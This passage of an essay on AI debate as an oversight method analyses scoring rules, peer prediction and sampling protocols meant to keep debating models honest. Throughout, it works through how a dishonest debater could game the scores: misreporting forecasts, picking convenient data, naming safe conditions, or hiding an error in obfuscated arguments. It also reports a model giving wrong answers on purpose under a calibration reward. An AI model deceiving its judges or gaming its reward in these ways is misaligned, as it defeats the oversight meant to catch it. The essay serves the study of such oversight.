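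Debaters without such training would probably start out overconfident. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) bases its finding of overconfidence mainly on debates between copies of the same model, where each side's chance of winning must be 50 percent.

### How much weight the score needs

A dishonest debater will accept a worse score if the lie wins enough debates. Suppose checks cover half of all conditions, and forecasting 10 percent instead of 60 raises the debater's overall chance of winning by 0.2. The lie adds 0.25 to its expected loss whenever someone checks. If developers weight the Brier loss at k times the value of a win, the lie stops paying when

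k × 0.5 × 0.25 ≥ 0.2,

which requires a weight of at least 1.6. More generally, the weight has to be at least g / [c(q − p)²], where g is the gain in win probability and c is the share of conditions checked. Checking every condition would halve the minimum weight to 0.8.

This weight deters the full lie but not smaller ones. Suppose the judge's opinion changes with the forecast, so that every 10 points the debater takes off it raise the debater's chance of winning by 4 points. At a weight of 1.6, the dishonest debater then does best by forecasting 35 percent, which raises its chance of winning by 10 points and lowers its expected score by the equivalent of only 5. At a weight of 8, it would forecast 55 percent. No finite weight stops the understatement completely, but a judge who knows how much debaters usually understate their forecasts can correct for it.

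The calculation also assumes that someone selects the scored checks at random. An opponent that knows the readings might check only the conditions that hold. Developers would then score a forecast only when its condition held, so the best forecast would always be 100 percent. The opponent can still choose its own checks to win the argument, but the score should depend on a separate random selection.

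Raising the weight can reward a model for answering wrong on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied rewards like those of Damani and colleagues with different weights on the Brier loss. Suppose the weight is 2 and a model has a 30 percent chance of answering correctly. If it tries and honestly reports 30 percent confidence, it earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, which is higher.

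Tan and colleagues observed this in training. With a weight of 2, a small model's accuracy on hard questions about incomplete sets of passages was 10 percent, compared with 21 percent when they rewarded only correctness. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell almost to zero. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With a weight of 1, accuracy on the questions about passages stayed close to normal.

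Their result doesn't give a maximum weight for debate, because a debater forecasts whether its condition holds, not whether it will succeed. But debaters can similarly get a good score without doing what developers want. A debater that names a safe condition such as "if traffic had doubled" can forecast 0.1 percent and expect a loss of only 0.001. At a weight of 1.6, with half of conditions checked, naming a real test lowers the honest debater's win probability by 0.8 × 0.09, or 7.2 points, while naming the safe condition lowers it by less than 0.1 points. On its own, the Brier loss makes safe conditions more attractive.

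Comparing the debater's forecast with the judge's largely solves this. A judge who thinks the traffic claim is 60 percent likely should expect the counters to refute it with probability 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 30 percent. Developers can set the debater's reward to the judge's loss minus the debater's. If the debater forecasts truthfully, this reward averages (p − r)², where r is the judge's forecast. An honest debater then expects a reward of 0.04, and a dishonest one that admits the chance of refutation is 60 percent expects 0.09. A safe condition earns almost nothing, because the judge can forecast it just as well. The judge should forecast before the debaters argue about the condition, so that neither debater can gain by misleading the judge first.

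With the same weight and frequency of checks, the honest debater's reward is worth 3.2 percentage points of win probability, which slightly more than offsets the 3 points it lost in the small game by naming a real test when its opponent risked nothing.

Developers could replace the Brier loss with a logarithmic rule, which is more sensitive at small probabilities, according to the textbook chapter *Scoring Rules*. If a debater forecasts 0.1 percent for a condition with a 10 percent chance of holding, its expected loss rises by about 0.37 under the logarithmic rule but only about 0.01 under the Brier loss, which lets it overstate its safety with little penalty. But the logarithmic loss has no upper limit, and Damani and colleagues point out that adding it to a reward for correctness can create an incentive to give wrong answers. Tan and colleagues found no sign of this when they scaled the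 logarithmic term down, and they suggest also barring forecasts very close to 0 or 100 percent.

### What an uncheckable answer should cost

A debater can avoid the score by naming a condition that nobody can check. Developers therefore need to penalize uncheckable answers heavily enough that a dishonest debater prefers to give a concrete answer with a truthful forecast.

Suppose a vague answer, like the false forecast, raises the dishonest debater's chance of winning by 20 points compared with admitting to 60 percent. Under the plain Brier loss, the admission also subtracts 0.8 × 0.24, or 19.2 points, from its score. The penalty for vagueness must then be at least 20 + 19.2 = 39.2 points. If developers instead score forecasts relative to the judge's, the admission adds 0.8 × 0.09, or 7.2 points, and the minimum penalty falls to 20 − 7.2 = 12.8 points.

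| Effect in points of win probability | Brier loss alone | Measured against the judge's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest debater's score for admitting to 60 percent | −19.2 | +7.2 |
| Minimum charge for an uncheckable answer | 39.2 | 12.8 |
| Honest debater's score for a checkable condition | −7.2 | +3.2 |
| Gap between honest debaters with and without a checkable condition | 32.0 | 16.0 |

If the judge already takes points off for vagueness, the dishonest debater gains less from a vague answer, so the separate penalty can be correspondingly lower. Applying both in full would penalise vague answers twice.

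Even the smaller penalty is hard on an honest debater that has no checkable condition. If it would have won 60 percent of debates, a 12.8-point penalty gives it the same reward as a debater that wins 47.2 percent without a penalty. Some of this pressure is useful, since a debater should be cautious about traffic claims that no traffic data could test. But if the city never installed counters on the streets in question, the debater loses points for a gap in the records. During training, it may learn to avoid such claims or to invent a poor condition.

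A better rule would waive the penalty unless the opponent could name an admissible condition that the debater had overlooked. The opponent has good reason to look for one, but if it finds an existing source only 80 percent of the time, a dishonest debater is penalized only 80 percent of the time, so the penalty has to rise from 12.8 to 16 points. An honest debater with no source available would normally lose no points. Value claims need a separate exemption, because they may lack a condition for reasons unrelated to missing data.

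### Why the higher score shouldn't win the debate

If developers add a separate score to each debater's reward, the game is no longer zero-sum. Both debaters could then gain by choosing conditions that were easy to forecast, which is a real risk when they are copies of the same model. To prevent this, developers can pay each debater the difference between the two losses:

reward = 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, plus k × (opponent's loss − own loss).

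The two rewards always add up to 1. A debater still scores best by forecasting truthfully, because changing its own forecast can't change its opponent's loss. If the honest debater's expected loss is 0.09 and its opponent falsely claims 10 percent, their expected losses differ by 0.40 in the honest debater's favour. If the opponent admits to 60 percent, the difference is 0.15.

The idea comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), which centres each forecaster's payment on the average payment to the others. This rewards better forecasters while still encouraging honest reporting.

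Scoring would be fairer if both debaters forecast both conditions without seeing each other's numbers. If each forecasts only its own, a debater whose condition is very unlikely to occur gets a lower expected loss than one whose condition is a real test. When both forecast the same condition, the p(1 − p) terms cancel, and the difference between their expected losses depends only on the accuracy of their forecasts. If the dishonest debater forecasts 10 percent for its own condition and its opponent correctly forecasts 60 percent, the opponent gains 0.49 − 0.24 = 0.25 on average. If the condition is a doubling of traffic, both forecast almost zero and neither gains anything.

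Awarding the whole debate to the debater with the lower loss would remove the incentive to be truthful. Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters, the first of whom thinks an event is 80 percent likely and the second 90 percent. If both report truthfully, the first scores better only if the event doesn't happen, which the first forecaster thinks is 20 percent likely. If the first reports 95 percent instead, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, and so expects to win with 80 percent probability.

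The problem is general. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that forecasters who want to beat a rival typically exaggerate towards zero or one. Witkowski and colleagues describe a real case from a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results. The winner modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then chose the forecasts most likely to earn a top-five finish.

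They also prove that no contest without chance can always make truthful forecasting strictly better than every alternative. Such a contest has only a finite number of results, while forecasters can report infinitely many probabilities, so some changes in a forecast don't affect who wins.

Their solution is a lottery. With two forecasters, each wins with probability

1/2 + 1/2 × (opponent's Brier loss − own Brier loss).

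In their example, the forecaster whose estimate is 80 percent thinks it has a 50.5 percent chance of winning if it reports that estimate truthfully and a 49.4 percent chance if it reports 95 percent. Exaggerating no longer helps, but the better forecaster wins only slightly more than half the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under some mild conditions, no other truthful contest can reliably do better for two forecasters and a single event.

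If a debate had to have a single winner, developers could settle some debates by the judge's verdict and others by this lottery. With the earlier numbers, the lottery would have to settle at least 76 percent of debates to deter the full lie, so the judge's verdict would hardly matter. But AI training doesn't need a single winner. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a critic could receive any fraction of the reward, and developers can likewise use a score difference as the reward.

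### What the score doesn't measure

The Brier loss shows how well a debater predicts its condition, but it doesn't directly show whether the debater believes its claim. The two are closely related only when the debater hasn't seen the readings. In that case, a debater that is 80 percent sure of the traffic claim should forecast a refutation with probability 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 20 percent. If it forecasts 60 percent while telling the judge that its claim is almost certainly true, the judge can point out the contradiction.

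A dishonest debater that already knows the readings can avoid this by picking, as before, a set of counters that happens to show a large fall. It then truthfully forecasts a zero percent chance of refutation. Its loss is zero, while an honest debater that hasn't seen its own readings has an expected loss of 0.09. Because it is better informed, the dishonest debater also does better when both are measured against the judge's forecast of 30 percent, scoring 0.09 to the honest debater's 0.04.

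If both debaters know the readings, comparing their forecasts also reveals nothing. So the score is most useful against a dishonest debater that doesn't know the result or can't choose which data to use.

### Forecasting the judge's belief

One remedy is to have the debater forecast what the judge will believe after the check. In the example, the judge's belief in the traffic claim starts at 60 percent, falls to 20 percent if the check refutes the claim, and rises to 77 percent if it doesn't. An honest debater that expects refutation 10 percent of the time should forecast 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 77, or about 71 percent. A dishonest one that expects refutation 60 percent of the time should forecast about 43 percent. Developers can score the forecast by its squared distance from the judge's actual belief, and the debater again does best by reporting what it really expects.

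This makes a safe condition easy to recognise, because the debater has to admit that the judge's belief will stay at 60 percent. It also discourages the debater from dismissing a refutation afterwards. If the debater predicted that the judge would take the finding seriously and then persuades the judge to ignore it, the forecast becomes less accurate.

However, a debater could forecast a small change in the judge's belief and then argue that the change should be small. Developers can prevent this by recording the judge's belief as soon as the reading arrives, before either side comments. The score also needs more weight than before, because a dishonest debater that forecasts 71 percent instead of 43 adds only about 0.08 to its expected loss, compared with 0.25 when it misreported the condition's probability. If the lie again raises its chance of winning by 0.2, the minimum weight is about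 4.9 instead of 1.6.

For questions that nobody can settle soon, researchers have used a related method called Reciprocal Scoring, in which top forecasters predict each other's judgments (*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*). In debate, the judge is weaker than the debaters, so a debater can score well by predicting the judge's mistakes. Like the original score, this one can reward knowledge that has little to do with whether the claim is true.

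### Paying for informative conditions

Developers could also reward a debater for choosing a condition that is likely to teach the judge something. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a way to measure this. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) put a question much like the probe to 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). Each participant named events that would substantially change their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

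McCaslin and colleagues turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much they would change their minds if it happened or didn't. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is the amount of uncertainty that learning its answer should remove.

For a belief b, they measure uncertainty by its entropy, H(b) = −b log b − (1 − b) log(1 − b). Entropy is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50 percent. If a condition holds with probability h, and the judge's belief would become b₁ if it holds and b₀ if it doesn't, its value is

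H(b) − [h × H(b₁) + (1 − h) × H(b₀)].

Dividing by H(b) gives the share of the judge's uncertainty that the check should remove. Applied to the four conditions for the traffic claim, with the same invented probabilities and a judge who starts at 60 percent, the formula gives:

| Condition | Share of the judge's uncertainty removed on average |
|---|---|
| Counters show a fall under 5 percent | 22% |
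| Counters show a fall under 10 percent | 21% |
| Traffic rose at one junction or more | 1% |
| Traffic doubled | 0.05% |

This single figure serves the purpose of both admissibility requirements, a high ratio and a reasonable chance of holding. It also gives developers a quantity to reward. In the small game, a dishonest debater facing a concrete opponent lost 12.3 more points by naming a real test than by naming a safe condition. To offset this loss, a bonus would have to be worth about 0.57 of a win for removing all of the judge's uncertainty, and proportionally less for removing part of it. Each debater could receive its own bonus minus its opponent's, which keeps the game zero-sum.

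The calculation should use the judge's estimates, since a debater could easily exaggerate how far a finding would change its view. Even then, a debater that picked the one convenient set of counters without saying so would receive the full bonus.

The institute's interviews suggest that good conditions are hard to find even for people with no reason to avoid them. McCaslin and colleagues offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions and asked for events with at least a 10 percent chance of happening. They noticed that interviewees still tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events, a tendency the interview technique may have encouraged. The best of the questions they compared removed only 6.3 percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average. At the rate calculated above, it would earn a debater less than 4 points.

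Still, among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from their interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. But the sample was small, and the superforecasters gave some estimates very quickly. Nobody yet knows whether they will change their minds as they predicted. The researchers hope to check this as questions start to resolve in 2030.

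McCaslin and colleagues also measured how much a finding should narrow a disagreement between two people. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that looked for such findings between people worried about AI and sceptics. One of the strongest for the period to 2030 was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. Measuring how much a disagreement should narrow relies on both sides reporting their actual beliefs, so when a debater is dishonest it is safer to measure how much the judge would learn.

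### Answers that nobody can check

Peer prediction is a way of scoring answers without knowing the truth. It rewards an answer that helps predict what other participants will say, on the theory that people who know something about the same facts give related answers.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested a version on language models. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after reading another's. The participant whose answer the expert read receives

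log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer).

The answer scores log 2, or about 0.69, if it doubles the probability that the expert gives to the other position, and zero if it leaves that probability unchanged.

To score the probe this way, developers could ask several models what evidence would count against the traffic claim on streets without counters. The reply "if drivers' underlying habits proved unchanged" would fit almost any claim about driving, so it would help the expert little. A reply about bus delays on those streets might score higher if other models that knew the area also mentioned buses.

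Qiu and colleagues build on an existing theorem about this kind of scoring. If all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher score. They also prove an approximate version for participants whose beliefs differ, if there are enough participants and experts from the same population.

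There are other equilibria, though. Suppose every participant always gives the "underlying habits" reply. The expert can already predict each reply with certainty, so every answer scores log 1 = 0. A participant that switches to an honest answer still scores 0, because the others' replies don't depend on anything it knows. Honest answers would score higher if everyone gave them, but if the models all became vague early in training, none could raise its score by changing alone.

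Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly.

The method worked less well when many participants were deceptive. In tests with four participants and the 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores favoured deception once at least half the participants were deceptive. With a smaller expert of 360 million parameters, the results became mixed only when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues say that the method often worked with just one honest and one deceptive participant. Even so, a debate in which half the participants are dishonest is close to the point where the method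 started to fail, so developers should add several models that have no stake in who wins.

The correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Debaters probably have the fewest checkable conditions to offer in subjects like the humanities, where peer prediction also did poorly. A good peer-prediction score might justify reducing the penalty for an honest debater that has nothing checkable to offer, but developers should first test the method on questions from the same field whose answers they know.

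## Claims that rest on many pieces of evidence

Under the rules so far, a debater is expected to name one finding that would make it withdraw its claim. An honest debater whose claim rests on many pieces of evidence may have no such finding.

### When no single finding should be decisive

Suppose the city has five independent sources on peak traffic. Each behaves like the counters in the earlier examples, refuting a true claim 10 percent of the time and a false one 60 percent of the time. The debater defending the charge starts at even odds and finds that all five sources support its claim. Each source multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.40 = 2.25, so the debater ends up 98 percent sure. A source that refuted the claim would instead divide the odds by 0.60/0.10 = 6. With one refutation, the odds would be 2.25⁴/6, or about 4.3, and the debater should still be 81 percent sure. With two, it should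 be 24 percent sure.

This debater can truthfully say that no single source would change its view. If a rule requires it to name one decisive condition, it has two bad options. It can promise to withdraw its claim if the counters on the northern bridges show a fall of less than 5 percent, even though it would still have good reason to believe the claim. Or it can answer truthfully and be penalized because the answer can't be checked.

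A dishonest debater can also say that its evidence is too broad for one finding to matter, so the judge shouldn't accept that reply on its own. The debater should have to say how much contrary evidence would change its view, for example "if at least two of these five sources show a fall under 5 percent". If someone checks all five, this condition refutes a true claim about 8 percent of the time and a false one about 91 percent. Relying on a single source does worse on both, at 10 and 60 percent.

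These figures depend on the sources being independent. If all five draw on the same faulty counters, they will fail together, and the joint condition will protect an honest debater no better than a single source would.

People who use a technique called double crux to settle real disagreements run into a similar difficulty. They look for one underlying belief that would change both their minds about the main question. Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, argues that such beliefs are rare on topics where reasonable people differ. *Death by a Single Cut* gives a mathematical example. There are several independent proofs that there are infinitely many primes, so a mistake in one of them wouldn't make anyone doubt the result. A theorem with only one known proof may have a crux.

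### Checking a random study

A joint condition may cover far more evidence than a judge can examine. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe a debate that needs only a small sample of that evidence. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. If the other debater, Bob, shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise, he picks one sub-claim to contest, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

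Suppose there are 90 studies of congestion charges in other cities, and both debaters agree that such charges work if more than half of the studies are sound and find that they work. Alice reports that 60 meet this standard. If her conclusion is false, at most 45 do, so she has misreported at least 15 of the 60. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he checks one of the 60 at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of catching her. With ten independent picks, the chance is at least 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 percent.

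How easily Bob catches a false conclusion depends on how many studies Alice counts in her favour:

| Studies Alice reports as supporting her, out of 90 | Fewest she must have misreported if her conclusion is false | Chance that one random check catches her | Chance that ten checks catch her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 65% |
| 60 | 15 | 25% | 94% |
| 75 | 30 | 40% | 99% |

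Exaggerating therefore makes a false conclusion easier to expose. A dishonest Alice would prefer to report a bare majority, such as 50 studies out of 99. One bad study would then be enough to overturn her claim, but Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The sensitivity test removes this advantage by letting Bob win if he objects that a single bad study would overturn the claim, even if he hasn't found one.

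The honest debater loses even if all 50 studies behind her claim are sound. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural because people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments at every step and would fail if any one of them were wrong. But it means that an honest debater with a true but narrowly supported claim can't win with such an argument.

### Measuring how fragile an argument is

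Li and colleagues use a measure called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, to cover other ways of combining evidence besides majority votes. Suppose someone wants to overturn Alice's conclusion by reversing some of her answers. They choose at random among the sets of answers that would do it, and they try to reverse each individual answer as rarely as possible. With 60 studies out of 90, they have to reverse 15, and if they spread their choice evenly, they reverse each of the 60 with probability 1/4. ρ is one divided by this probability, which is 4.

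In an argument with 100 steps that must all be true, reversing any one step overturns the conclusion. A saboteur can therefore overturn it while changing each step only 1 percent of the time, so ρ is 100. A claim that depends on a single finding has a ρ of 1, because the saboteur must change that finding every time. Such a claim is easy to check, and so is one supported by a comfortable majority of the evidence. The hard cases are arguments with many steps in which an error in any one step overturns the conclusion.

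Formally, ρ is the answer to a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under constraints that are also sums. Let S contain every set of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion, and give each set B in S a weight w_B of zero or more. Then

ρ = the largest possible value of Σ w_B, provided that for each answer i, the weights of the sets containing i add up to at most 1.

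In the majority example, the sets that matter are all the groups of 15 that can be drawn from the 60 supporting studies. Each study belongs to a quarter of these groups, so if every group gets equal weight, the total weight can reach 4 before any study exceeds its limit of 1.

This program has a counterpart, called its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual puts a weight tᵢ of zero or more on each answer instead:

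ρ = the smallest possible value of Σ tᵢ, provided that the weights in every set B in S add up to at least 1.

Here each supporting study gets a weight of 1/15, for a total of 60/15 = 4. Bob uses these weights to choose which answer to contest, picking answer i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would overturn it. Her wrong answers therefore form one of the sets in S, and their weights add up to at least 1. So Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, whichever lies Alice chose.

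The weights matter most when some evidence counts for more than the rest. Suppose the traffic claim rests on a comparison with streets outside the zone, worth three points, and four smaller sources worth one point each. The claim stands if sources worth at least four of the seven points support it, and Alice says all five do. The dual gives the comparison a weight of 3/4 and each smaller source 1/4, so ρ is 1.75. Bob contests the comparison with probability 3/7 and each smaller source with probability 1/7, so he catches a false conclusion at least 57 percent of the time. If he picked one of the five sources uniformly at random, Alice could lie about the comparison and one smaller source and get caught only 40 percent of the time.

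### Several levels of argument

A sub-claim such as "this study is sound" may be too complicated for a judge, so Alice may have to split it again. In a debate with d levels, each with a sensitivity of at most ρ, the chance of catching a false conclusion in one run is at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, the chance is at least 1/64.

Each run needs only one human judgment, about the sub-claim at the bottom. After 293 runs, and so 293 judgments, Bob would have caught a false conclusion with 99 percent probability. Checking everything at the bottom would take 90³ = 729,000 judgments if every claim split into 90 parts.

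Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least 4, and the questions at the bottom are all different. A method that is right at least 95 percent of the time, whichever answer is correct, then needs at least 0.9 × 64, or 58, judgments.

The protocol makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. An honest Alice wins every run if she can answer all the sub-claims and keep her argument below the sensitivity limit, so no lie can do better. If her conclusion is false, Bob's sampling rule works even if he can't predict how she will lie.

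In a three-level debate, Bob may catch a lie in only one run out of 64. If the rules reward each run separately, lying lowers Alice's win rate by 1.6 percentage points. Honesty is still her best strategy, but training will need many debates to detect such a small difference.

### Sampling as an answer to the probe

The protocol suggests that debaters could better answer "What evidence would change your view?" by stating how much of their evidence would have to fail. A debater with 60 supporting studies could reply, "If at least a quarter of these studies fail, I withdraw the claim." A debater with 50 studies out of 99 would have to say "if even one fails", which would reveal how fragile its case is. If it said "a quarter" instead, its opponent could show the mistake with simple arithmetic, without reading any of the studies.

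The judge can then test the condition on a random sample of the studies. For the test to be fair, the debater should list the studies and say what counts as failing before anyone draws the sample.

In Li and colleagues' version of the protocol, Alice loses the run if a single sub-claim is found false. This rule is harmless if an honest Alice never misreads a study, but it needs changing because a real honest debater might be wrong about 3 of its 60 studies. Those mistakes wouldn't affect the majority, yet ten checks would find at least one of them 40 percent of the time. A safer rule would be to draw 20 studies, allowing repeats, and count the claim as refuted only if at least three draws fail. An honest debater with 3 bad studies would then lose about 8 percent of the time, and one with 15 bad studies about 91 percent.

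Sampling also can't detect a misleading list. A dishonest debater could add sound studies that have little to do with congestion charges, and they would all pass. The opponent must therefore be able to challenge the list and the rule for combining the studies before the draw. Li and colleagues likewise assume that all sides agree at the start on the rule for combining answers, and a debater who proposes an invalid split loses immediately.

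### When nobody can find the mistake

Random checks work well when a false conclusion needs many false parts. But a dishonest debater can instead build a long argument with one fatal mistake that neither side can locate. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They encountered it in their physics debates with human players. Cross-examining earlier copies of a debater doesn't solve it, because the copies can't locate the mistake either.

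Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A quick test shows that it has prime factors. The dishonest debater says it has none, and splits the claim into "there is no prime factor below X" and "there is no prime factor above X". The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false but can't say which without making progress on factoring the number, which is far too hard. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than running the quick test. In the physics debates, they found no similar sign that would expose the dishonest argument.

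They also describe a general method, in which the dishonest debater picks a plausible sub-claim that has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the final answer is wrong, then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer. One of these two statements must be false, but the opponent can't tell which, and the debater can split both again in the same way. In their version for formal logic, ten rounds of splitting would produce 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false. An opponent who checks a step at random has about a 0.1 percent chance of picking the false one.

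Suppose the debater defending the charge derives its 10 percent cut from a long series of adjustments for factors such as weather, roadworks and fuel prices. The opponent has good independent evidence that the result is wrong, but every adjustment looks reasonable. If the judge asks what would change the opponent's view of the calculation, the opponent can only say that it contains a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent attacking a correct calculation would say the same. Barnes and Christiano point out that the judge can barely tell these cases apart, because nearly every step anyone checks will be correct in both.

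A rule that makes the opponent name the faulty step would therefore favour whoever writes the longest argument. The sensitivity test doesn't require the opponent to name it. If all 1,024 steps have to be true, ρ is 1,024, and the argument fails before anyone looks for the mistake. However, an honest argument with the same structure also fails the test.

### Letting the opponent spread its doubt

Prover-estimator debate is an earlier answer to the same problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a corrected version of the protocol, which was first published in 2025. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She splits that sub-claim, and the process repeats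 until the judge can settle the last one directly.

In each round, Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they are inconsistent in the other direction. The larger the inconsistency, the more she gains or loses. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice hides one false sub-claim among ten, and neither debater knows which one it is. Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's probability is off by only 10 points. If she hides the mistake again in the next round, he will be off by about 1 point. Her reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gets very little. Bob can keep her reward low without finding the mistake, as long as his probabilities reflect his uncertainty about where it is.

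More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can produce probabilities that Alice can't tell from the true ones, using a limited multiple of her computing effort. That multiple grows about eightfold with each extra sub-claim in a split, so the guarantee is practical only when a claim is split into a few parts. Ninety studies would have to be grouped in several layers.

A dishonest Bob can abuse the freedom to spread his doubt across many steps. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 100 steps, all of which are correct. Bob can say that exactly one of them is false and that each has a 1 percent chance of being the false one. He then rejects her conclusion completely while being off by only 1 percentage point on each step, so Alice has little to gain from exposing him.

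To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest arguments to be stable, meaning that if the probability of each sub-claim changes by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion changes by at most ρε. They show that the smallest possible ρ equals the fractional block sensitivity of the argument. An honest Alice needs a stable argument to be sure of winning. Bob can defeat a false claim without one, so when no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true.

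Li and colleagues' protocol handles the same kinds of problem as prover-estimator debate, and its main advance is a stronger guarantee. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways, and it only has to work on average over many questions. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob follows a sampling rule that works on each question separately.

It is still unclear how many real claims have stable arguments. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) reported that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports a claim, but they left open whether judges can tell that evidence is independent. Beth Barnes commented on their post that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples, and that stability excludes any proof that needs every step to be correct. She also thought the honest players in her experiments might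 have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

### What the guarantees assume

Both 2026 papers treat human judgment as an oracle that gives one fixed answer to each question, and they define the truth by those answers. If judges consistently accept studies with a certain flaw, a debater who relies on such studies wins, and the result counts as correct under the theorems. Irving acknowledged in the discussion of the 2025 post that consistent human bias could make the answer wrong even if someone examined every branch of the argument. Buhl and colleagues list good human input among the things a safety argument based on debate still needs.

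Occasional mistakes by the judge are also a problem. Suppose the judge gets 5 percent of the final questions wrong at random. In a one-level debate with ρ at 4, an honest Alice then loses 5 percent of runs and a dishonest Alice loses at least 27.5 percent, a difference that is easy to notice. With three levels, a dishonest Alice may lose only 6.4 percent, and it would take about 2,900 runs to tell the two apart with 95 percent reliability. For the probe, this favours joint conditions that a judge can test in one step.

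The guarantee for an honest Alice also assumes that she can answer every sub-claim and find a split that passes the sensitivity test. An expert who is right because of long experience may be unable to do either. Barnes and Christiano noted that experts are often justified in being 90 percent sure of something without being able to write out an argument a layperson could check.

It is also unclear whether models would learn to play this way. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's probabilities didn't become reliably more accurate, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims drifted away from the original claim,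 and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50 percent.

Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. Their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and their debates were short. They also didn't test arguments with deliberately hidden mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a better-trained estimator could handle an obfuscated argument.

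## Value claims, for which no finding would change the view

Philosophers argued about the question "What would change your view?" long before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Theology & Falsification*, a short 1950 paper, Antony Flew asked religious believers what, for them, would disprove God's love or existence. He began with a story about two explorers who find a jungle clearing full of flowers and weeds. One is sure that a gardener tends it. They keep watch, put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds. When nobody turns up, the believer explains that the gardener is invisible, has no scent and can't feel shocks. The other explorer, a sceptic, asks how this gardener differs from no gardener at all.

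Flew argued that to assert something is to deny its opposite, so people who would let nothing count against their claim haven't denied anything, and therefore haven't asserted anything either. Much like the believer, the debater who defends its traffic claim by talking about "underlying habits" started with a claim that a test could have refuted and ended with one that no test could refute.

R. M. Hare, replying to Flew, conceded defeat on that ground but denied that every conviction is an assertion. He imagined a lunatic convinced that all university dons want to murder him, who takes each friendly don as further proof of their cunning. The lunatic asserts nothing by Flew's test, yet something is clearly wrong with his outlook. Hare called such an outlook a "blik" and thought that everyone has some. For example, he trusted the steel in his car's steering, although no number of safe journeys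 could prove that it would hold on the next one, while someone with the opposite blik would never get into a car.

Hare's theory of moral language is more relevant to debate than his example of a blik about steel, which isn't a value claim because steering can fail. *The Collapse of the Fact Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (Putnam, 2004) explains that, on Hare's theory, a person who says "I ought to do X" as a value judgment also accepts the command "Let me do X". A command can't be true or false, so on this theory no finding could refute the part of a moral judgment that recommends something.

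The theologian Basil Mitchell gave a different reply. In his story, a wartime partisan meets a stranger who says he leads the resistance, and decides to trust him. Later the stranger appears in police uniform, handing patriots to the enemy. The partisan's friends ask what the stranger would have to do before the partisan admitted his mistake, and the partisan refuses to answer. Mitchell thought the evidence counts against the partisan's belief, but nobody could say in advance when holding on to it would become silly. In debate, this refusal should get no special treatment, because whether the stranger is on the partisan's side is a question of fact, and a debater can answer the probe with a joint condition, such as a number of betrayals.

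### When "nothing would" is the truth

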